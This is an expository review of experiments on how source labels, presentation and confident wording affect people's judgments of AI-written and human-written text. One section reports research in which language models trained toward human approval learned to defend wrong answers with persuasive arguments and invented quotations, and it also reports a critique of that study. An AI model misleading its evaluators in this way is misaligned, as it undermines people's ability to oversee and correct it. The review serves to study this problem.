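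Texts that raters guess are AI-written can score lower than the rest even when beliefs about the source have no effect on ratings. In an invented example, raters give 100 good texts a score of 5 and 100 poor texts a score of 3, whoever they think wrote them. They guess "AI" for 20 of the good texts and 60 of the poor ones, so the texts they guess are AI-written average 3.5 and the rest average about 4.3.

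| Guess | Good texts (score 5) | Poor texts (score 3) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 20 | 60 | 3.50 |
| "Human" | 80 | 40 | 4.33 |

Texts that raters attribute to an AI score 0.83 lower on average, but changing a rater's belief about the source wouldn't change any score. Comparing only ratings of the same text doesn't solve the problem. If 200 people read one text and only half of them like it, their opinions of the text could influence their guesses and produce exactly the same table.

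The link can also hide a real penalty. Suppose now that believing a text is by an AI lowers its score by 0.5, but that raters associate AI with polished writing and guess "AI" for 60 of the good texts and 20 of the poor ones. The averages are then

guessed "AI": (60 × 4.5 + 20 × 2.5) / 80 = 4.00

guessed "human": (40 × 5 + 80 × 3) / 120 ≈ 3.67

Texts that raters attribute to an AI now score higher, even though believing that a text came from an AI always lowers the score a rater gives it. Something similar could have happened with the advice, where raters often recognised the models' answers and preferred them.

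*Know Your Author* reports a real experiment with a pattern much like the one in the table, with perceived effort in place of the source. Randomly assigned labels changed how much effort readers thought had gone into a story but had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed it. Still, readers who inferred more effort enjoyed the story more. One explanation is that people who enjoyed the story credited its author with more work, although an experiment with 254 people could have missed a small effect of the labels.

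Raters who are asked to guess the source before they rate may start looking for signs of AI, as the guessers did with the abstracts. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by asking about AI only after all the ratings. Asking afterwards can still affect the guess, since someone who has just given an answer a low score may take the score as a clue. To measure the question's effect, researchers could ask a random half of the raters before the rating and the other half afterwards.

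Randomly assigned labels can show whether belief about the source changes ratings, but they measure the effect of being told, which may differ from the effect of a private suspicion. A subtler method is to give a random half of the raters a reminder that some writers use AI. Researchers would then compare the two whole groups, without sorting anyone by their guess. If the reminder raised the share of people who believed in an AI author from 10% to 40% and lowered the average rating by 0.12, the effect of the belief would be

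−0.12 / (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.4

This works only if the reminder affects ratings solely by changing who people think wrote the text. A reminder that also made people read more critically would make the penalty look too large. Randomly assigned clues have the same weakness. Kadoma and colleagues varied the freelancers' names and photos and found some evidence that people suspected men of using AI more than women, and foreign writers more than Americans. But a name can also affect ratings for reasons unrelated to AI.

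These difficulties also matter for ordinary blinded ratings, because hiding the label removes only part of its effect if raters can partly guess the source.

### The same words as a chat or an encyclopedia article

Layout is another clue that researchers can assign at random. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people four short texts on subjects such as Canada and the US Senate. The texts appeared as a ChatGPT conversation, a Wikipedia page or plain text. In every layout, half of the texts really came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT.

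The layout made no significant difference to how competent, trustworthy, clear or engaging the texts seemed. The median for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts. People found ChatGPT's texts somewhat clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, whatever the layout. A text that looks like a chat doesn't guarantee that readers thought about its author, so Huschens and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people find ChatGPT's texts as credible as human ones even when they know the source. The researchers had found no major mistakes in the texts, so the experiment couldn't show whether layout affects how well people notice errors.

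For *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people. They gave everyone the same answers to general questions, such as what to do when you meet a wolf. Some people read the answers on what looked like a Wikipedia page, some watched a video of ChatGPT typing them, and some heard Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speak them. Half of the answers contained mistakes. The wolf answer, for example, included the correct advice to make loud noises but the wrong reason for it, which was to avoid being noticed.

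People rated the accurate answers as more credible than the faulty ones, and the size of that gap measures how well they told the two apart. In both experiments, the gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia page. The gap for the typed chat was significantly smaller than for the encyclopedia page in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212).

In the second experiment, half of the participants saw versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia. This made no detectable difference, so the brand names don't seem to be responsible. A better reputation can't explain the higher ratings for the spoken answers either, because people rated the encyclopedia highest when Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each kind of source was in general. If people had used the layout only to judge which source to trust, they should have found the encyclopedia's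 answers the most credible.

Anderl and colleagues think that the conversational form makes people less critical, perhaps because they expect a conversation partner to be truthful. Pace could also matter, since readers of a page can go back to a sentence, while a video plays at a set speed. This might help explain why Huschens and colleagues found no effect with still images, though their texts also contained few errors. Showing the finished chat as a still image with the same mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

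## How labels affect the detection of false statements and bad arguments

A source label, such as the voice assistant label in Anderl and colleagues' experiments, can change how well people tell accurate texts from faulty ones. It can also make people more trusting or more doubtful of both. An experiment that tests only false texts can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Lower scores without better judgment

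Let C be the average score that raters give to correct texts under some label, and W the average score they give to wrong ones. Their discrimination is C − W, and their general level of acceptance is (C + W) / 2. An acceptance shift is a change in that level. Any effect of a label on the two scores is then a combination of the two:

change in C = acceptance shift + ½ × change in discrimination

change in W = acceptance shift − ½ × change in discrimination

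Here are some invented averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Label A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Label B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both labels lower the score of wrong answers by 0.5, so both would seem to work in an experiment with only wrong answers. Suppose that half of the answers are wrong, individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people rely on any answer they score above 3.25. Without a label, they rely on 77% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Under label A, they rely on 60% and 23%. They avoid more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, and they make the right decision 69% of the time with or without the label. Under label B, they make the right decision 77% of the time.

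Choices between two answers follow the same pattern. Raters score a correct answer above a wrong one 76% of the time without a label and under label A, and 86% of the time under label B.

AI labels on news headlines seem to make readers more skeptical of headlines in general, including true ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect three times as large.

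This is what one would expect from a label that gives only a text's source. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes such labels from warnings that prompt people to ask whether a claim is true.

### Bad arguments credited to a person

A label can also change the scores of bad texts but not those of good ones. *Label Over Logic?* found this with comments on news articles. Some of the comments contained a logical fallacy, an error of reasoning that can make a weak argument seem convincing. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

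The researchers recruited 505 Americans and gave each of them 32 comments, half with a fallacy and half without. They rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 to 5. About a fifth of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of four labels, chosen at random for each person and repeated on every comment. People had written all the comments with help from an AI, so only one of the labels was true.

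| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and no label changed their scores significantly. But fallacious comments scored almost a point higher with the label "human" than with no label, which reduced people's discrimination between sound and fallacious comments by about 70%. The label "AI" made no significant difference compared with no label. Without the unlabeled comments for comparison, the effect of the "human" label would have been hidden, and the "AI" label would have seemed to make people more careful.

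The label "human" may have raised the scores of fallacious comments because people look less hard for flaws when they think a person wrote a comment, and give it nearly 4 unless they notice one. If a comment scores 3.84 when the rater sees nothing wrong with it and 2 when the rater notices the fallacy, the averages in the table imply that people noticed 78% of the fallacies without a label, 71% under the label "AI" and 27% under the label "human". The scores of sound comments would stay the same because they have no flaws to overlook. A general preference for human authors may be a weaker explanation, since it should have raised the scores of sound comments too, which had more than a point of room on the scale.

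Reading times fit this explanation. People who saw either of the two "human" labels took 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds per comment. They may have missed fallacies because they read faster, but they may also have finished sooner because they noticed fewer flaws to stop and think about.

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, but these ratings would not have revealed which participants had missed the flaws. For fallacious comments, confidence averaged 3.79 out of 5 under the label "human" and 3.87 under "AI". Only participants who saw no label were significantly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones, and the difference was just 0.11.

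The two mixed labels had very different effects, although both mention a person and an AI. When the researchers asked how the comments had been produced, participants tended to describe "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas checked by a person. They seem to have cared most about who had the idea. With fiction, however, Raj and colleagues found that crediting a person who had used AI lowered ratings about as much as crediting an AI alone. Polishing may matter more in a story, where the wording is a large part of the work.

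In this experiment, people who saw no label trusted the commenter about as little as those who were told that an AI had written the comments (2.83 and 2.93 out of 5, against 3.69 for the label "human"). This is odd because in Zhu and Molnar's experiment with emails, people who were told nothing rated the sender as if a person had written every word. The people who saw no label here may have suspected AI, or the explicit statement that a person had written everything may have reassured the group that saw "human".

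The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The label "human" raised ratings of the fallacious comments by 0.95 points, about three times the largest label effect on relationship advice, which people also rated on a 5-point scale. The result stayed the same when the researchers left out the 90 people who misremembered their label, so inattention doesn't explain it. Repeating the label 32 times may have strengthened the effect. The researchers note that experts often disagree about which comments in this collection contain a fallacy. This makes the gaps harder to interpret in absolute terms, but it can't explain the differences between groups that read the same comments.

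### True posts down, false posts up

In an experiment in China, an AI label lowered the credibility of true health posts and raised that of false ones. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the reliability of eight short posts, written in the style of the social network Weibo, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote all of them from articles on an official website that corrects rumours. Four posts gave the correct information and four repeated the rumour. Each post had an equal chance of appearing with or without a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

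The published results are easy to misread. They come from a regression, which expresses every group as a difference from one reference group, in this case true posts with the notice. The largest coefficient is −0.922, but this is not the effect of the notice on false posts. It is one of three numbers that must be added to find the score of a false post without the notice:

0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = −0.626

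The same method gives the other groups.

| | Without notice | With notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.209 | 0 (reference) | −0.209 |
| False posts | −0.626 | 0.087 | +0.713 |
| Discrimination | 0.835 | −0.087 | −0.922 |

With the notice, people no longer rated true posts higher than false ones. False posts scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The notice also raised overall acceptance by about 0.25, because acceptance of false posts rose more than acceptance of true posts fell.

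One possible explanation is that the notice left people unsure what to think, so they chose a score near the middle of the scale. This would lower the scores of true posts and raise those of false ones, even if nobody believed that an AI makes a rumour more credible. The researchers had also chosen posts with widely separated scores in a pilot test, above 3.5 for true posts and between 1.5 and 2.5 for false ones, so both had room to move towards the middle.

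A partial pull towards the middle is probably not the whole explanation, because it would have left part of the gap, and the gap vanished. Both kinds of post also ended up much closer to where the true posts had started than to where the false posts had. The coefficients don't show whether that point was near 3, because the regression also adjusts for topic, age, education and gender.

The notice's effect also varied with people's attitudes towards AI. For posts about food safety, it raised the scores of false posts by 1.42 among people with a relatively favourable view of AI and by 0.69 among those with a relatively unfavourable one. It lowered the scores of true posts by 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. If the notice had only made people noncommittal, the group that moved more on false posts should also have moved more on true ones. Instead, the group with the less favourable view moved less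 on false posts and more on true ones. People's opinion of AI seems to have carried over to the posts, perhaps in addition to a shift towards the middle of the scale. However, the researchers measured these attitudes after the ratings, so the posts may have influenced them.

The drop for true posts agrees with other research. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing at the start that an AI had produced public health messages made them less credible and reduced the information people retained by 17%. The rise for false posts is harder to accept, since Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines. The rise also comes from only four posts, two on each topic. For people with an average view of AI, the notice raised the scores of the false food posts by 1.05, compared with 0.71 overall, so its effect on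 the false disease posts must have been much smaller. Peculiarities of one or two posts could therefore explain much of the result.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The American and Chinese experiments differ mostly in the size of the effect. Compared with no label, the label "AI" lowered Americans' scores for sound comments by 0.06 and raised those for fallacious ones by 0.13, which narrowed the gap between them by 0.19. Chance could easily explain such small differences, but they are in the same directions as in China. There, the gap narrowed by 0.92, and people who saw an AI notice couldn't tell true posts from false ones. Americans who saw the label "AI" were good at detecting fallacies mainly in comparison with those who saw the label "human", which the Chinese experiment didn't include.

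The Chinese researchers suggest that people in China see AI as objective and advanced, partly because official accounts present it as a sign of national progress. This could explain why the notice made false posts more credible, but a high opinion of AI alone should have made true posts more credible too, and they became less so. Differences between the two experiments' samples may matter as much as differences between the countries. Both experiments used volunteers, and more than half of the Chinese participants were in their twenties. Wang and colleagues, who tested AI labels on a random sample of British adults, suggest that earlier results conflict partly because most experiments rely on volunteers.

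A more convincing explanation is that readers can find a fallacy by reading a comment closely, but can't tell from a post alone whether a food causes cancer. Readers who don't already know must go by how plausible the claim sounds, and a source label can more easily change that impression. This would explain why the AI label weakened discrimination more for health posts, though not why it raised the scores of false ones.

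The wording may have contributed to that. The American labels only named an author, while the Chinese notice stated that AI had been detected. Some readers may have assumed that the platform also checked facts, and that a post with no other warning had passed. This is a guess, but the word "expert" may also have helped the AI label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

Participants in both experiments knew they might see faulty material. The Americans had read a short introduction to errors of reasoning, and the Chinese participants knew that some posts would be incorrect. But each American saw only one label, whereas most Chinese participants saw posts with and without the notice. They could compare the two and may have concluded that a person had written the posts without the notice. An experiment that used both kinds of material and both labels in each country could separate these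 explanations.

### Medical answers from an older model

Medical questions come closer to what people ask chatbots. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, so the number of mistakes it made is weak evidence about current models. The experiments are still useful because they combined true and false source labels with answers of different accuracy.

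Four physicians judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate. A "yes" counted for 3 points, a "maybe" for 2 and a "no" for 1. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy. The rest counted as low accuracy, a group that could include answers that weren't clearly wrong. For example, an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" fell into this group, and "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the patient's situation.

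The researchers then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers for experiments with the general public. In the first, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did no better than chance. They were right about 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

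In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told the source. All ratings except the first are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than doctors' answers. They also rated low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than doctors' answers on every measure, but not significantly. People distinguished only weakly between the two kinds of AI answer. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly in validity, trustworthiness or completeness, and the gap in trustworthiness was only 0.20.

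One pair of answers shows why false statements are hard for a layperson to detect. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds sensible to someone who doesn't know the subject.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors usually contribute to such forums voluntarily and may not have been trying to give their most thorough answers. Participants also rated the doctors' answers less understandable, at 3.97 out of 5 compared with 4.48 for low-accuracy AI answers. The physicians graded how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, but not how much harm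 it could do, although Shekar and colleagues warn that people would follow potentially harmful advice.

### What a doctor's name added

In the third experiment, 100 people rated the same answers after reading that all of them came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random. The table shows average trustworthiness.

| | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
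|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Discrimination between the AI answers | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The label "doctor" significantly raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers, by 0.45 compared with either "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI". The labels made no significant difference for low-accuracy answers. The label "doctor assisted by AI" did not raise trust in AI answers compared with "AI", and it lowered trust in the doctors' own answers by 0.40 compared with "doctor". Most other ratings, including whether people would follow the advice, did not change significantly with the label.

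The doctor's name appeared to raise ratings of good answers more than poor ones, widening the gap between them, but the evidence for this is weak. Shekar and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the label's effect differed between the two kinds of AI answer. Each label had only about 33 readers, and each reader rated only ten answers. If the gap did widen, the result is the opposite of the one for news comments, where a human label raised ratings of bad texts but not good ones. Readers might have noticed small weaknesses in the poorer answers and found them out of place in a doctor's reply.

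### When the graders know the source

Both kinds of result depend on grades from physicians who knew they were grading an AI. Shekar and colleagues tested whether this knowledge affected the grades. Three of the original four physicians also graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians graded both sets of answers without knowing the source. Each answer got three grades under each condition, for a maximum total of 9 points.

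| Average accuracy | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |

The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers 1.12 points lower than the doctors' answers, while the difference among those who didn't know was 0.13 points and not significant. Both groups gave the doctors' answers almost the same score, so the first group wasn't simply stricter.

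The difference between average scores of 7.00 and 8.11 is large enough to affect which answers count as inaccurate. Scaled from three graders to four, 7.00 becomes 9.3 points, below the cutoff of 10 for high accuracy, and 8.11 becomes 10.8, above it. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers might therefore have met the cutoff if the graders hadn't known who wrote them, so people who trusted those answers weren't necessarily fooled.

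Knowing that an AI had written the answers may instead have made the physicians look harder and find real errors that the other group missed, much as readers of news comments found fewer fallacies when they thought a person had written the comments. We can't tell from the grades, because they are also the only measure of which answers were right. Finding out would require an independent answer key, such as published treatment guidelines. Only three physicians knew the source, and they graded the doctors' answers after the AI answers, so their personal standards or the order could also have affected the grades.

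### From comments and posts to chatbot answers

Chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer, so the "human" label, which impaired detection the most in the American experiment, seldom applies. It does apply when people pass a chatbot's answer on under their own name, as in an email, a forum reply or a doctor's message to a patient. If the result for news comments holds for such texts, readers will overlook more errors in them than if they had read them in the chatbot.

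The experiments also used short texts. Even the medical answers averaged fewer than 50 words, while a current chatbot may write several paragraphs in reply to the user's own question. A longer answer contains more claims that could reveal an error, but also more correct material that could make the error seem credible. Chatbot users can also ask follow-up questions, which participants in these experiments could not do.

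Errors were also unusually common. Half of the comments and half of the health posts were faulty, and participants expected to find mistakes. An acceptance shift does more harm when most answers are correct. In the invented example from the start of this section, label A made no difference to the share of right decisions when half of the answers were wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the same label reduces that share from 76% to 61%, because people reject many more correct answers and only a few more wrong ones. The label might still be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting one harmful answer can matter more than rejecting many good ones. It also does less harm if doubt leads people to check an answer instead of rejecting it, as Buchanan and Hickman's readers could do by paying for a fact-check.

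For people who rate models against each other, a loss of discrimination is a bigger problem than an acceptance shift. A shift that affects every answer equally cancels out in a comparison. But if raters tell right from wrong less well, a more accurate model loses part of its lead. Suppose two models differ only in how often they are right, 90% of the time for one and 70% for the other. The difference between their average scores is then

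(0.90 − 0.70) × discrimination

Americans showed a discrimination of 1.47 for unlabelled comments, which gives the better model a lead of 0.29 points. Their discrimination was only 0.42 for comments labelled "human", which reduces the lead to 0.08. None of these experiments labelled answers with the names of different models, so it is unknown whether a trusted model's name makes raters overlook errors in the same way.

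## Confident wording in wrong answers, and what raters expect of the source

Someone who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds as well as by who wrote it. Confident wording presents a claim as certain, either with a phrase such as "I am sure that" or by expressing no doubt. Hedged wording expresses doubt, as in "I am not sure that" or "this may be". Both kinds of wording can appear in right and wrong answers, so how sure an answer sounds is separate from how likely it is to be right.

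If raters expect a lot of a model, confident wording could make its mistakes even more convincing, make no further difference, or make raters more disappointed when they notice the mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied wording and expectations in separate experiments, so the evidence on how the two combine is indirect.

### Confidence inside the model and on the page

A language model computes probabilities for the words it might write next, and researchers can use these to estimate how strongly it favours an answer. The estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a probability of 80% are correct. Estimates can be well calibrated without helping to identify wrong answers. A model that gives every answer a probability of 75% and is right three times out of four is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all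 have the same probability.

The AUC, a common measure of that separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 for one such score across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In an example from the paper, a model that withheld uncertain answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers. Even a model that matched its wording to its internal confidence would therefore state some wrong answers firmly.

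*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first part, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

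| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the estimates follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.59 means that readers rated right answers only about 0.3 standard deviations above wrong ones. For the models' internal confidence, the gap was about 1 standard deviation. Readers also had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the answers. On the exam questions, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

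In the second part, another 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with only the opening phrase and the answer. People believed the answer more when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also raised belief, but they didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version without an explanation, with moderate evidence that the two don't differ. Since readers could barely tell which answers were right, confident wording almost certainly made them believe more of the wrong ones too.

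A model instructed to sound unsure changed its wording and also wrote reasons for doubt. One explanation about two carts that collide and stick together included a warning that they might not move in the same direction. Readers may have responded to such reasons as well as to the opening phrase. The bare statements avoid this problem, but the main comparison combines all three lengths.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers separated right from wrong answers better than readers of the ordinary explanations did. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, which would also have required knowing a better answer when the model's was doubtful.

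### Factual errors in assertive answers

Raters may miss errors even when they are asked to find them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the texts authoritative and others cautious. Paid online workers, who could look things up, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many texts the workers and the researchers each thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

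| Hidden instruction | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The workers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are uncertain because they checked only about 60 texts per instruction, and they could see the tone too. Their 12.5% for cautious texts probably represents fewer than ten texts. But the workers' figures rest on several times as many texts. They would be hard to explain even if assertive and cautious texts were equally accurate, because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the workers should have found fewer errors in them.

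Assertive texts also scored higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 across texts, although good texts may simply seem more assertive. In a separate analysis, refusing a request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores would therefore reward accuracy only weakly and might reward sounding sure. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but this is weak evidence about the effect of training because the models differed in many other ways.

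### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training towards human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They compared small models before and after this training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program written by a model. The participants did not know which version of a model had produced the output. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only the cases that both versions got wrong.

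| Task and what the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, scores based on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, scores based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Afterward, they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations, and raters more often said they were completely certain that a wrong answer to a story question was right. Raters had the same information about the source in both conditions, so the increase came from the text, not from their expectations. Better arguments and invented evidence probably contributed along with confident wording.

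These percentages don't show what ordinary preference training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code, reran part of the training, and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers didn't receive the story at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

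With a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, training on scores based on Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the model also mattered. They reran only this version of the training and didn't repeat the human ratings.

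The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, namely that people approved far more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded plausibility with little regard for truth. It is still unclear how often normal training has this effect. The models tested were small and based on Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Three predictions for a trusted source

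Suppose a label leads raters to expect a lot of a model, and the model then gives a wrong answer in confident words. The high expectations and the confident wording could each raise the answer's score. Or either one could be enough to stop raters from looking for errors, so that the other adds little. High expectations could also lower the score if raters notice the mistake and feel let down, especially if the answer sounded certain. Here are some invented average scores for a wrong answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

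| Hypothesis | High expectation, confident | High expectation, hedged | Low expectation, confident | Low expectation, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two add up | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Either is enough | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Backfire, among raters who notice the error | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averages over all raters could be misleading. If half of the raters notice the error and score as in the bottom row, while the others score as in the top row, the average score when expectations are high is 2.35 with or without confident wording. When expectations are low, it is 2.50 with confident wording and 2.25 without. This pattern looks like the middle hypothesis, although no rater behaved that way.

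Researchers could collect a first rating, point out the error to a random half of the raters, and then ask everyone to rate the answer again. Sorting raters by whether they noticed the error themselves would not work, because expectation and wording may affect who notices. Researchers would also need ratings of correct answers with the same labels and wording, to distinguish a change in how readily raters accept any answer from a change in how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones.

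None of the experiments described here varied the source label, the wording and the correctness of the answer together, so we can only choose between the hypotheses by inference from experiments that varied one or two of these factors.

Expectations and wording can each affect people's judgments on their own. The label "human" raised the scores of fallacious news comments by almost a point, and confident wording raised belief in the answers that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Their participants knew that every answer came from a language model, and the wording still affected them, whatever they expected of such models. This counts against the idea that tone is unimportant whenever people moderately trust the source. It doesn't show whether tone matters when people think they are using the best model available.

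### Wrong verdicts from a labelled AI

Fact-checking experiments come closer to testing wrong statements from a known source. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) told 300 Americans they were testing an AI assistant for checking health claims. Participants rated how true each of ten claims was, saw the assistant's verdict and rated the claim again. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, others also saw a vague or irrelevant explanation, and the rest saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

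Depending on the claim and the explanation, between 41% and 89% of people moved towards the verdict. Five of the verdicts were wrong, and the majority had been right about three of those claims beforehand. The majority was still right about all three after a bare verdict, two after a verdict with a poor explanation, and none after a verdict with a plausible explanation. Every group saw an AI label, so the label's own effect is unknown. Asking for a second rating straight after the verdict may also have encouraged people to change their minds.

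Averaged over the ten claims, the correlation between participants' trust in the assistant and how far they moved towards its verdict was about 0.30 when they saw only the verdict, 0.27 when it came with a poor explanation and 0.16 when it came with a plausible one. Trust seemed to matter less when the text was convincing by itself, which offers some support for the hypothesis that either high expectations of the source or convincing text is enough to sway people. But participants reported their trust after seeing the advice, each group had only about 100 people, and the explanations differed in plausibility rather than in how confident they sounded.

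DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used a chatbot's real mistakes. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked roughly half of the participants whether they believed each headline. Some participants also saw a fact-check labelled as ChatGPT's, produced by GPT-3.5, an old model that often had no information about the news in question.

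| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT called four true headlines false, and belief in those headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its verdicts than among people who saw no fact-checks. Overall, the verdicts didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, although ChatGPT identified 90% of the false ones. Fact-checks by people raised the difference in belief between true and false headlines by 18 points. Those fact-checks differed from ChatGPT's in content as well as source, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source label.

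Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about also rose, by 9.12 points. This rise may have been partly reasonable, since 13 of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict were true, and a reader might have noticed that ChatGPT usually called false headlines false. But that doesn't fully explain it, because the same verdict didn't significantly raise belief in the 13 true headlines. With only two false headlines, their particular content could also have caused the rise.

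ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show how much a confident endorsement raises belief in a falsehood. Sergeeva and colleagues included wrong endorsements, but didn't vary how confident the endorsements were.

### What changes when people notice errors

The older research on prediction programs is the most relevant to the backfire hypothesis, which concerns people who have found a mistake. In 2019, Yin and colleagues told people a program's supposed accuracy and then showed them how often it was right. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a high stated accuracy raised trust, but the effect shrank when people saw a lower accuracy in practice.

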